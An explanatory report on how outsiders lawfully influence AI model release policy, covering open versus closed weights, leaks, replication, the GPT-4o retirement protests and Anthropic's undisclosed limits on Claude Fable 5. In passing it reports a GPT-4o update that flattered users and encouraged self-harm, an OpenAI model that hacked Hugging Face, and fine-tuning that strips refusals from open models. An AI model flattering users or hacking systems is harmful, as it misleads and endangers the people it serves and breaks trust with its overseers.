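# How the public and developers can lawfully influence AI release policy, and how well it works

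## Who decides how an AI model is released, and what may outsiders do about it?

An AI release policy is a set of rules on whether, when, to whom and on what terms an AI model becomes available, and on how it may later change or be withdrawn. The companies and research groups that develop models write most of these rules for themselves, and governments set limits on them. The rules mainly govern a model's weights, a file of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model.

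Outsiders press for opposing changes to release policy. Some want developers to publish more models for anyone to download, so that researchers can examine them and small firms can build on them without depending on a supplier. Others want developers to test for longer, restrict access or hold a model back, because the same openness helps people who mean harm. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes this tension as central to release decisions, since openness spreads power that a few rich companies would otherwise hold, while restricting access makes misuse easier to contain.

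### What a release decision contains

Developers can release a model at several levels of access, ranging from closed to open. Solaiman laid out six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of AI risk, has a similar scale with seven. That scale refers to application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's own software send requests to a model on the company's servers, and to fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use.

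| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Example | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo | Everything |
| Hosted access | Use the model in the company's app or website | Midjourney v7 | Access, version, filters, price |
| API access | Connect their own software to the model | Anthropic's Claude 4 | Access, version, filters, price |
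| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model on the company's servers | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Access, version, filters, price |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Future versions only |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | Also study how the developer made it | BigScience's BLOOM | Future versions only |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | EleutherAI's GPT-J | Future versions only |

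The borders between categories are disputable. Solaiman counted BLOOM as fully open, but it is one step lower on the later scale, among models whose licences restrict use.

A developer can also choose who gets access first, which is called staged release. OpenAI used it in 2019 for its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes, smallest first, over nine months while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Staged release is hard to enforce once approved users have the files, because they can pass them on. Even a short gap between stages carries some risk. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, opened hosted access.

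Licence terms can matter as much as the form of release. In its September 2026 analysis *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, RedMonk, a firm that follows the software industry, found that 51% of the 96 models it tracked were open in some fashion, but that terms often changed from one version to the next. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model under a standard open-source licence, but the licence for its 2.4-trillion-parameter version restricts commercial use. Chinese developers typically published weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, whereas American developers often took a hundred days or more, if they published them at all.

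Companies also set usage limits on hosted models, such as caps on requests, forbidden purposes and identity checks. The last decision about a hosted model is to retire it, withdrawing a model that people have been using, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Releasing a model does not guarantee that people can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own equipment took at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Even if a campaign for open weights succeeds, most of its supporters may therefore still have to rent access to the model from someone else.

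### Why published weights cannot be recalled

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by the next day Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government lifted the controls in under three weeks, according to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

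This was possible because every customer reached the models through servers that Anthropic controlled. Downloaded weights, however, are on other people's machines. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but they cannot remove copies stored privately or posted elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to the hosted GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

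Safeguards also weaken once a model can be downloaded. Anyone who runs it can switch off the filters that came with it, and enough further training can make it stop refusing harmful requests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for a developer to suspend release when a model crosses a red line. If the danger is discovered only after release, the framework provides for responses in wider society but not for a recall.

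Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so people who want them kept private have to win before publication, every time the question comes up, while people who want them published need to win only once. Local copies stay as they are, but with hosted models neither side's gains are safe because, as Solaiman and colleagues note, a provider can block a user at any time or change a model without notice.

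### Who decides, and what moves them

Company leaders make most release decisions, and their boards can usually replace the chief executive. Several large developers have published their own release rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's rules bar it from releasing a model that it rates as high risk. NVIDIA's rules require approval from the head of a business unit at the fourth of five risk levels, and from an independent committee at the fifth. These rules are mostly voluntary, and one study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

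Companies weigh arguments about safety or openness against revenue, rivals, legal exposure, reputation and the views of staff. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to publish weights, because people who run models buy its processors. A company that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

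Legislatures set the limits within which companies decide how to release models. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's framework act all impose duties on some developers or systems. The first two mainly require developers to document and disclose how they handle risk. Legislators respond to voters, party leaders, donors and organised groups, and usually act slowly.

Agencies can move much faster. The Commerce Department sent the June order, which Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented. That month, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. By August, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the administration was requiring advance notice of new releases. Officials answer to the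 president or minister above them and to the courts that review their decisions, and they are bound by the statutes that give them power. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent and based on technical facts, and complained that the June order met neither condition.

Courts act only when someone brings a case, and that person must ordinarily have a legal stake in the result. Judges do not decide cases by how many people have signed a petition. But a ruling can strike down an agency's order, or award damages so large that companies stop a kind of release because it is too expensive.

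### Leaving, objecting and building an alternative

The usual terms for how people can respond to an organisation that disappoints them come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is when customers stop buying or members leave, and voice is when they "express their dissatisfaction directly to management or to some other authority". A company learns from a cancelled subscription that it has lost a customer, but it can learn from a complaint why the customer is dissatisfied. The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave.

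Although leaving a hosted AI service is easy in principle, James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argues that it gets harder over time as the company accumulates the customer's data and history with the model. Someone who runs downloaded weights, however, can ignore the developer's later decisions.

*Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020), a study of online communities, distinguishes affective voice, such as a debate, which seeks to persuade, from effective voice, such as a vote, which binds the decision-maker through a known procedure. Nearly everything that users can direct at an AI company is affective, so the company may listen or not. Governments are subject to more binding forms of voice, including elections and lawsuits. The American notice-and-comment procedure falls somewhere between the two, since an agency must consider the public's comments on a proposed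 rule but need not agree with them.

A third option is to build an alternative. Frey and Schneider adopt the term "entrepreneurial exit" for leaving by creating what one wanted. They point to open-source software, where a programmer can copy a whole project with one command and develop it in another direction. This is harder with AI models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most people who want to build their own version start from weights that somebody else has published. Their ability to leave therefore depends on an earlier decision to release those weights. An existing alternative can still affect a company that has ignored petitions, because it takes customers away.

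### Which routes are legitimate

Under one usable definition, influence is legitimate if it is lawful, the people behind it disclose who they are, and the decision stays with those accountable for it. Lawfulness keeps everyone under the same rules. Disclosure lets the decision-maker judge how many people are speaking and what they stand to gain. The decision stays with accountable people because someone has to answer for the result, and a person who seizes a decision usually does not. The definition does not depend on whether a model should be open.

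The leak of Meta's LLaMA models in 2023 shows how the tests apply. Meta announced LLaMA in February and offered the weights to researchers approved case by case, under a noncommercial licence. On 3 March, a week after requests opened, a file for downloading the weights appeared on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta defended its approach to sharing the models and appeared to be filing takedown requests, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. One request to GitHub alleged copyright infringement.

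The law has not settled whether copyright covers model weights, so it is unclear how far the leak was unlawful, but an approved researcher who passed the weights on would probably still have broken Meta's terms. The leak was not done openly, since it came from a member of a largely anonymous forum. It fails most clearly on accountability, because the uploader decided for everyone that the weights would be public and did not have to explain that decision to anyone. When US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta on 6 June 2023, they had nobody else to question. They asked who had been consulted about the risk and how the company had decided to share the model. They acknowledged that open models help research and competition, but argued that Meta should have foreseen the spread.

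The person who leaks a model is the only one who judges whether its developer had good reason to withhold it. The leak may have given thousands of people a useful tool that a slow approval process had denied them, but someone could just as easily leak a model that was withheld for good reason.

Threats of violence are unlawful, and they also fail on accountability because a frightened executive is no longer the one deciding. Warning a company that its customers will leave, or a senator that voters will remember the decision, attaches a lawful consequence to one choice but still leaves the company or senator to decide. Submitting comments to an agency under false names fails on openness, and may well be illegal if the names belong to real people who never agreed. A comment openly marked as anonymous deceives nobody, though an official may reasonably give it less weight.

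Civil disobedience falls outside the lawful routes because protesters break the law on purpose, however good their reasons. It is still much closer to those routes than the leak was. Protesters who block a company's entrance, give their names and accept arrest are open about who they are and leave the release decision with the company, so treating the two alike would miss what was wrong with the leak.

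Paid lobbying is lawful within disclosure rules, and the official still decides, so it passes all three tests unless the lobbyist conceals the client, for example by hiding a company behind an invented citizens' group. The more serious objection is that lobbying is unfair, because money buys meetings that ordinary people cannot get. If access becomes so constant that an agency ends up serving the companies it regulates, which is called regulatory capture, lobbying also fails the accountability test, even though no single meeting did.

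### How to tell whether an action changed anything

Campaigners often take credit for decisions that would have been made anyway, and companies often deny giving in to pressure when they did. The effect that matters is counterfactual influence, the difference an action made compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this directly, but four questions narrow the possibilities: whether the demand came before the decision, whether the decision matched the demand, whether the decision-maker gave the demand as a reason, and what else could explain the change.

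Tarn, an invented company, offers a speech-recognition model only through an API. In January one of its engineers shows a conference slide promising downloadable weights for research use by June. In March, 400 medical researchers sign an open letter asking for the full model's weights and for permission to use it in public clinics, which are not allowed to send patients' recordings to outside servers. In April a rival publishes a similar model for research only. In May Tarn publishes the weights of a smaller version, under a licence that allows research and use in public clinics. In its announcement, Tarn thanks the signatories for raising the needs of clinics.

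The letter came before the release but after the slide, so it cannot be the source of the plan to publish weights. If Tarn was already 90% likely to publish, the letter can have raised that chance by ten percentage points at most. The release only partly matched the request, since the researchers asked for the full model and got a smaller one. Tarn did cite the letter as a reason, but only for the clinics. A public thank-you is fairly weak evidence of influence because companies like to look responsive, but one that credits a single clause is stronger evidence than general praise for "the community".

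Tarn's earlier plan and the rival's release each explain why Tarn released the weights, but neither explains the permission for clinics, which was missing from both the slide and the rival's licence. So the researchers' letter probably secured that clause, did little or nothing to bring about the release, and didn't get them what they wanted on the size of the model. But if it came out that Tarn's biggest hospital customer had privately asked for the same permission in February, the researchers would deserve only part of the credit for the clause, and perhaps very little.

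## Can open-source work change what AI companies release?

Open-source developers can affect a company's release decisions without asking it for anything. They can reproduce a model the company is withholding, offer its customers a free substitute, or write software that makes published weights easier to run. Each of these actions changes what the company gains or loses by keeping a model closed, but the company still decides how to respond.

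### Replication: GPT-2 in 2019

A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous assumes that nobody else will soon publish a similar one. Once the company has described or demonstrated the model, outsiders know that the method works, and they can collect similar data, rent processors and train a copy. If they publish the copy, people who mean harm can use it. Withholding the original then protects the public much less, while researchers and customers still go without it, so the company has little reason to keep withholding it.

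The staged release of GPT-2 was an early test. In February 2019 OpenAI published a version with 124 million weights and held back the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of the full model and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI staff and others he decided against it because he didn't want to set a precedent for overriding another group's safety concerns. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published a copy with 1.5 billion weights. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text.

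OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, almost eleven weeks later. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that others had published larger models since August, but it presented the release as the last step of a plan already under way and reported no strong evidence of misuse. The copies probably made withholding the model harder to justify, but there is no sign that they brought the release forward.

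Few outsiders could now afford to repeat this with a leading model, so mostly rival companies do it. They can also use distillation, a cheaper method that trains one model on another's outputs. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reported signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used outputs from OpenAI's o1 to train its R1 model. OpenAI had argued against publishing weights partly because Chinese firms would use them to improve their own models, but distillation needs only a hosted model's answers. Distillation is not clearly lawful, however, and *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models.

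### Free substitutes and shared tools

A free model can draw customers away from a paid one even if it is somewhat worse. Once the weights are public, any hosting company can offer the model if the licence allows it, and the hosts compete on price because they all sell the same model. Seven such services offered Muse Spark Open on the day its weights came out, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Customers who want lower bills, or who cannot send their data to an outside company, then have an alternative. Others leave because closed models refuse or restrict the work they need. After an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face's staff defended it with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as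 Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

A company that is losing customers to free substitutes can cut its prices, improve its model or publish weights of its own. Only publishing weights changes its release policy, and the company has a commercial motive to make the published model weaker than the one it sells. Google, for example, sells access to its large Gemini models and publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. Competition from free substitutes is therefore more likely to lead a company to publish a weaker model alongside its closed flagship than to publish the flagship.

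Shared tools make it more worthwhile for companies to publish model weights. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran Meta's LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. LLaMA's weights had leaked a week earlier, but Gerganov's code did not contain them. The program relied on quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. The smallest LLaMA had about 7 billion weights. Storing them at 4 bits each instead of the usual 16 reduced their size from 14 gigabytes to 3.5, with some loss of accuracy.

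Other contributors extended llama.cpp to more models and more kinds of processor. A company that publishes weights can now reach people with ordinary computers without writing software for every machine, and those people find faults and new uses for free. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument to investors in April 2023, three months before Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. He said Meta could benefit from other people's improvements if the industry standardised on its tools. This is better evidence than a public thank-you to developers, because investors want to know how giving something away will make money.

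By October 2026, llama.cpp was one of seven programs that Meta listed for running Muse Spark Open. Two of the others come from NVIDIA and Apple, which have their own reasons to make models run well on their hardware, so contributors to community projects deserve only part of the credit for reducing the work of publishing a model. Software also can't remove the need for large amounts of memory. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, which would fill 408 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. For running it at home, Meta suggests two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

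### DeepSeek, a question on Reddit and gpt-oss

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence that allowed commercial use. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 did. By the end of January, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in the United States. OpenUK, a British organisation for open technology, said in a July 2026 review that R1 cost 20% as much as comparable models.

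During a Reddit question-and-answer session with several OpenAI leaders on 31 January, a user asked whether the company would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI was discussing this. He said he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but that some colleagues disagreed and the change was not the highest priority. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, added that OpenAI had made no final decision (Sherrer, 2025, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*).

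In February Altman asked his followers on X whether they would rather have a small model about as capable as OpenAI's o3-mini or the best model that could run on a phone. A narrow majority chose the first. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model within months. The same day the company posted a form asking developers about their experience with other open models and the features they wanted. It also planned feedback sessions in San Francisco, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to Shapiro (2025, *OpenAI to Launch First Open-Weight Language Model Since GPT-2*).

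Altman postponed the release in June and again on 11 July, when he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests. On 5 August OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

#### Requests or competition?

Altman answered the Reddit question by saying that OpenAI was already having that discussion, so the question did not start it. Developers had also been asking for weights for years, since OpenAI stopped publishing those of its main language models after GPT-2. The change by the end of January was that DeepSeek had published R1, eleven days before Altman's answer. In the same session, he credited R1 with OpenAI's decision to show users more of its models' reasoning. That was a separate decision, but it shows that OpenAI's leaders were already changing their plans because of R1.

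DeepSeek was probably not the only cause. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, told Goldman that he did not see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek. He thought value was moving from models to the systems customers built around them, and that OpenAI wanted a place in those systems. Some customers could not use a hosted model, such as a bank that kept its data on its own machines or a factory whose equipment was offline. Meta was another competitor, since its Llama models had become the standard choice for open development in the West. OpenAI described its models at release as a proactive effort to give users what they wanted, but Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, judged that they were also clearly a response to open-source competition.

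These explanations are compatible. OpenAI probably treated a familiar request from customers as more urgent once those customers could get what they wanted from DeepSeek or Meta. Volunteers contributed at most indirectly. OpenUK describes R1, the model that worried OpenAI, as a product of the open-source tradition of building on other people's published work, but DeepSeek developed it with its own researchers and processors.

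#### What the feedback changed

The form and the sessions came after the decision to publish, so they cannot have caused it. They did not settle the main question about the licence either, because Altman ruled out any user limit like Meta's on the day the form went up. Meta required services with more than 700 million monthly users to get special permission to use Llama.

The poll on X is more likely to have influenced the product, because it came before the announcement and the released models matched the result. The larger gpt-oss model outperformed o3-mini, and neither gpt-oss model was designed for phones. But OpenAI had chosen both options in the poll, and it may already have been leaning towards the one that won. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) credits "feedback from the open-source community" but doesn't identify which features came from it. Some features, such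 as adjustable reasoning effort and the ability to run on modest hardware, would have been obvious requests. OpenAI quantised most of the weights to 4.25 bits each, so the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor and the smaller one can run with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Outsiders also influenced the safety tests. OpenAI imitated an attacker by further training gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and it used outside feedback on how to do this. An internal safety group concluded that even the altered model stayed below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both fields.

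OpenAI then compared gpt-oss-120b with other developers' published open models and found that on most biology tests at least one of them scored about as well. It concluded that publishing gpt-oss was unlikely to add much to what open models could already do. The GPT-2 copies invited the same reasoning in 2019, and this comparison is probably where earlier open releases most directly affected OpenAI's decision. But if each developer compares its model only with the best one already published, every release can seem to add little danger while the total keeps growing. OpenAI's separate test against a fixed risk level partly addresses this problem.

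### Who supplies open models?

*Economies of Open Intelligence* traces how the supply of open models changed, using Hugging Face records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers counted at most one download per user, per model, per day. For the main results, they counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, because old software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

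| Who posted the model | Share of downloads, whole period | Share of downloads, year to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with no affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Organisations based in China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| Organisations based in the US | 27.5% | 15.8% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of model downloads. In the latest year, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen group together had 14%, and China's share passed the United States' share for the first time. This gave American companies that wanted developers to build on their models a good reason to publish new ones, whether or not anyone petitioned them.

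Many of the unaffiliated users and online groups post adapted or compressed versions of models that companies trained, so their large share of downloads does not mean that amateurs trained most of the models. Three groups that mainly repackage models this way, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. They help decide which models ordinary people can run, but they depend on companies to keep publishing new ones.

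The models also became less open about their training data. Models whose developers disclosed and shared this data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% by 2025. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since a downloaded model may serve a million customers or never run. The records also end within weeks of the gpt-oss release, so they cannot show whether OpenAI won developers back.

### Why contributors have little say over the next model

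In an ordinary open-source project, a programmer can propose a change to the code, and the maintainers can merge it into the next version. If the maintainers refuse too often, contributors can fork the project, which means leaving with a copy of it. Many OpenOffice contributors did this when they set up LibreOffice, another office suite. The threat of a fork gives contributors some power over the maintainers.

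Contributors to AI models have much less of this power, as Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) found in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*. They collected public data on 1.12 million models on Hugging Face from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5% had any comments or proposed changes. Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average, and larger communities tended to decline more steeply. People usually gathered around a new release, tried to get it running and moved on to the next.

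One reason is that a model's weights come out of a single training process, so nobody can correct them line by line as they would correct code. Outsiders mostly edit the documentation instead. They can also fine-tune the model and publish the result as a separate model, but the original developer is free to ignore it and usually trains the next version from scratch, with its own data and processors. A fork gives dissenters little leverage because most users have already moved to a newer model by the time they organise one.

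The other reason is that the model's owner makes the rules. Meta required people who wanted Llama 3 to accept its licence and provide personal details, and the company could reject their requests. Choksi and colleagues found 53 replies in a single thread about rejected requests, and in some threads users pointed one another to copies elsewhere. The licence also barred people from training other models on Llama's outputs, though Zuckerberg defended such training in 2026, arguing that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. OpenAI restricted the use of its speech-recognition model Whisper far less, but kept the training data and training code to itself. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments on Whisper, mainly to help users with technical problems.

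Geneformer, a model for studying gene activity, was an exception. A group of researchers maintained it, answered requests for data and received substantial technical contributions from outsiders. It was also the only one of the busiest models that the study classed as open in both how it was trained and how people could use it. Outsiders can apparently do more when they have the training materials as well as the weights, though one specialised scientific model is weak evidence for a general rule.

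The study covers only Hugging Face, but much of the discussion about open models happens on Discord and Reddit, where some communities last longer. It also barely covers people who write tools. The maintainers of tools such as llama.cpp decide which models to support and how well, so a company that wants a wide audience has reason to share technical details with them before a launch. OpenAI named llama.cpp among the partners it worked with before releasing gpt-oss. These partners can influence the file format and documentation, but that does not give them a say in whether the company publishes its next model.

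### Open-weight release in late 2026

Meta has changed course twice in 2026. It had become known among AI developers for its downloadable Llama models, and in 2024 Zuckerberg called open source necessary for a good future with AI. But in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from its earlier strategy. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) reported that the company had begun to favour models it could charge for. On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and on 15 October it published those of the much larger Muse Spark Open.

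In an essay published with Glimmer, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. Nolan (2026) suggested more commercial motives in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, its investors wanted reassurance, and openness gave it a political argument for government support. Developers' reactions to the closed launch cannot explain the whole reversal, because Meta had already said in April that it hoped to open-source later versions (Quartz, 2026).

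Community work still gave Meta a reason to return to open weights. Nolan notes that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry even while its rivals earned more from closed models, because so many outside developers built on it. But those developers did not gain control over the terms. Meta attached "limited commercial terms" to Muse Spark Open, though many developers can use it free. Contributors also have no role comparable to that of the independent board Zuckerberg has promised, which, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), would have the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them.

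OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still generally keep their most advanced models closed. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and by August Reuters was describing Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as rivals to the top American systems. Some of these developers are also becoming more restrictive. Alibaba, for example, limited commercial use of the largest Qwen3.8-Max.

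OpenUK reports that China's latest five-year plan puts more emphasis on making money from open AI and less on spreading it, although Xi Jinping reaffirmed the country's commitment to open source in July 2026. Government policy and the need for revenue explain the tighter terms better than anything contributors asked for. Community tools may have added to the pressure to tighten terms, because making a model easier to run also helps other companies sell access to it without paying the developer. A licence that restricts commercial use lets the developer charge those companies while researchers and hobbyists keep using the weights.

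## When do companies reverse a decision after users and developers object?

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back within days after users protested. In February 2026 it removed the model again and did not bring it back, although about 22,000 people had signed a petition to keep it. The two episodes are unusually easy to compare because they involved the same company, the same model and probably many of the same protesters. Both times, users could complain or stop using ChatGPT, but OpenAI was free to ignore them.

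### Why OpenAI restored GPT-4o and then retired it

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 6–7 August 2025 and took GPT-4o away from most users without warning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes how thousands of people posted petitions and complaints within hours. One student told Sam Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman acknowledged the complaints within days, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an optional older model for paying subscribers.

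OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers to its paid Plus and Pro plans had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The protest almost certainly caused the restoration. Users asked for GPT-4o back before OpenAI restored it, OpenAI gave their protest as its reason, and it is hard to see why else a company would bring back a model it had withdrawn days earlier.

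On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models now had the personality and creative abilities people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It added that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
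| Paying customers affected | Yes | Yes |
| Replacement | GPT-5, which protesters found colder and less creative | GPT-5.2, with a choice of styles and controls for warmth |
| Reported use of GPT-4o | No figure given | 0.1% of users a day |
| Cost reason given | None | Retirement frees effort for more popular models |
| Safety reason given | None | None |

Paying customers lost the model both times, so their money alone did not decide the outcome. The number of people still using GPT-4o probably mattered more, though the 0.1% figure could still mean hundreds of thousands of people on a service with hundreds of millions of users. The share among subscribers would have been higher if OpenAI counted everyone on ChatGPT, because people on free plans could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had also made newer models the default, and many people never change a default. Even so, a model that so few people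 select is much easier to withdraw than one that most customers were using the week before.

The 15 days' notice addressed one complaint from August, that people had lost the model in the middle of their work, but it didn't help those who wanted to keep GPT-4o permanently. Better substitutes probably mattered more, because people who had missed a friendly or imaginative assistant could switch to them. OpenAI said the August feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Acting on the complaints left fewer people with a reason to complain the next time.

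Cost is harder to judge because OpenAI published no figure. Each model needs processors and staff, and its cost per user rises as people stop using it. But OpenAI left GPT-4o in its API for the time being, so removing it from ChatGPT could not have saved the whole cost of running it.

Safety may have been an unstated reason. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, and a company might avoid citing such problems for legal reasons when it retires a model. But in the same announcement OpenAI promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" and a version of ChatGPT for adults, which companies don't usually do when they withdraw a product as too risky.

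The August campaign therefore kept GPT-4o available for about six more months and, if OpenAI's account is right, made its successors warmer, but it won users no lasting right to the model.

### What the #Keep4o protesters objected to

Lai collected the public English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, leaving 1,482 after removing duplicates. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13% of the posts expressed practical dependence on GPT-4o. Some of these came from people who had built their working routines around it, and one creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 6% expressed both. Most posts, 59%, fitted none of the themes.

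The 27% figure for attachment must be based on a narrower definition than the study's list of relationship themes. One theme on that list, treating the model as more than a tool, appeared in 33% of posts.

Lai then asked why individual disappointment had turned into a collective protest. Word searches identified posts that described a loss of choice and posts that mentioned rights, consent or a say in decisions. Of the posts about lost choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Language of grief and betrayal appeared in 19.3% of the posts about lost choice and 13.4% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

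Most of the extra rights language came from 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced" or "imposed". About half of these posts claimed rights. Another 41 posts said more mildly that OpenAI had removed a choice, and they claimed rights no more often than posts that did not mention choice. This fits reactance, a psychological theory that people push back when someone openly takes away a freedom. On that view, OpenAI could have avoided part of the protest by keeping GPT-4o available as an option from the start, even with GPT-5 as the default.

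However, the link is weaker than the percentages make it look. Someone who writes that OpenAI forced a model on its users is close to claiming a right to choose, so the two searches partly measured the same thing. The search for lost choice was also so narrow that it found only 10% to 16% of the posts that human readers had put in that category, which left most posts about lost choice in the comparison group.

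The sample is also narrow. Its 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of them. Lai covered one platform, one language and nine days. People who write for an audience may also exaggerate their grief or anger. Nobody can estimate from these posts how many ChatGPT users wanted GPT-4o back. Lai also did not study OpenAI's side of the decision, though the posts show that protesters knew whom to address, since 39% of the replies in the sample went to Altman's account.

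The study is more useful for understanding February. Someone who depends on a tool can switch once a good enough replacement exists, but many #Keep4o users did not think their companion could be moved to another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote about a persona. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai discusses, but few #Keep4o posts described plans like that. This kind of attachment produces intense protest, but a company can satisfy it only by keeping the model, and by February OpenAI no longer wanted to do that.

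### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. On page 13, Anthropic disclosed that it would secretly weaken the model's answers to some requests about developing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage's examples were software for the main stage of training, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI processors. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

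Fable already had limits on other subjects, which Anthropic disclosed to users. If someone asked about hacking, biology or chemistry, or seemed to be trying to distil the model, Anthropic told them a limit applied and passed the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. If someone asked about AI development, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would not tell them that it had limited the model. Anthropic might alter the request before the model received it, adjust the model's internal signals while it ran, or fine-tune a small part of the model to be less effective.

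Anthropic argued that its terms already banned the use of Claude to build competing models, and that it did not want to speed up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had aimed the limits at Chinese AI laboratories but that the strongest reaction came from Western researchers.

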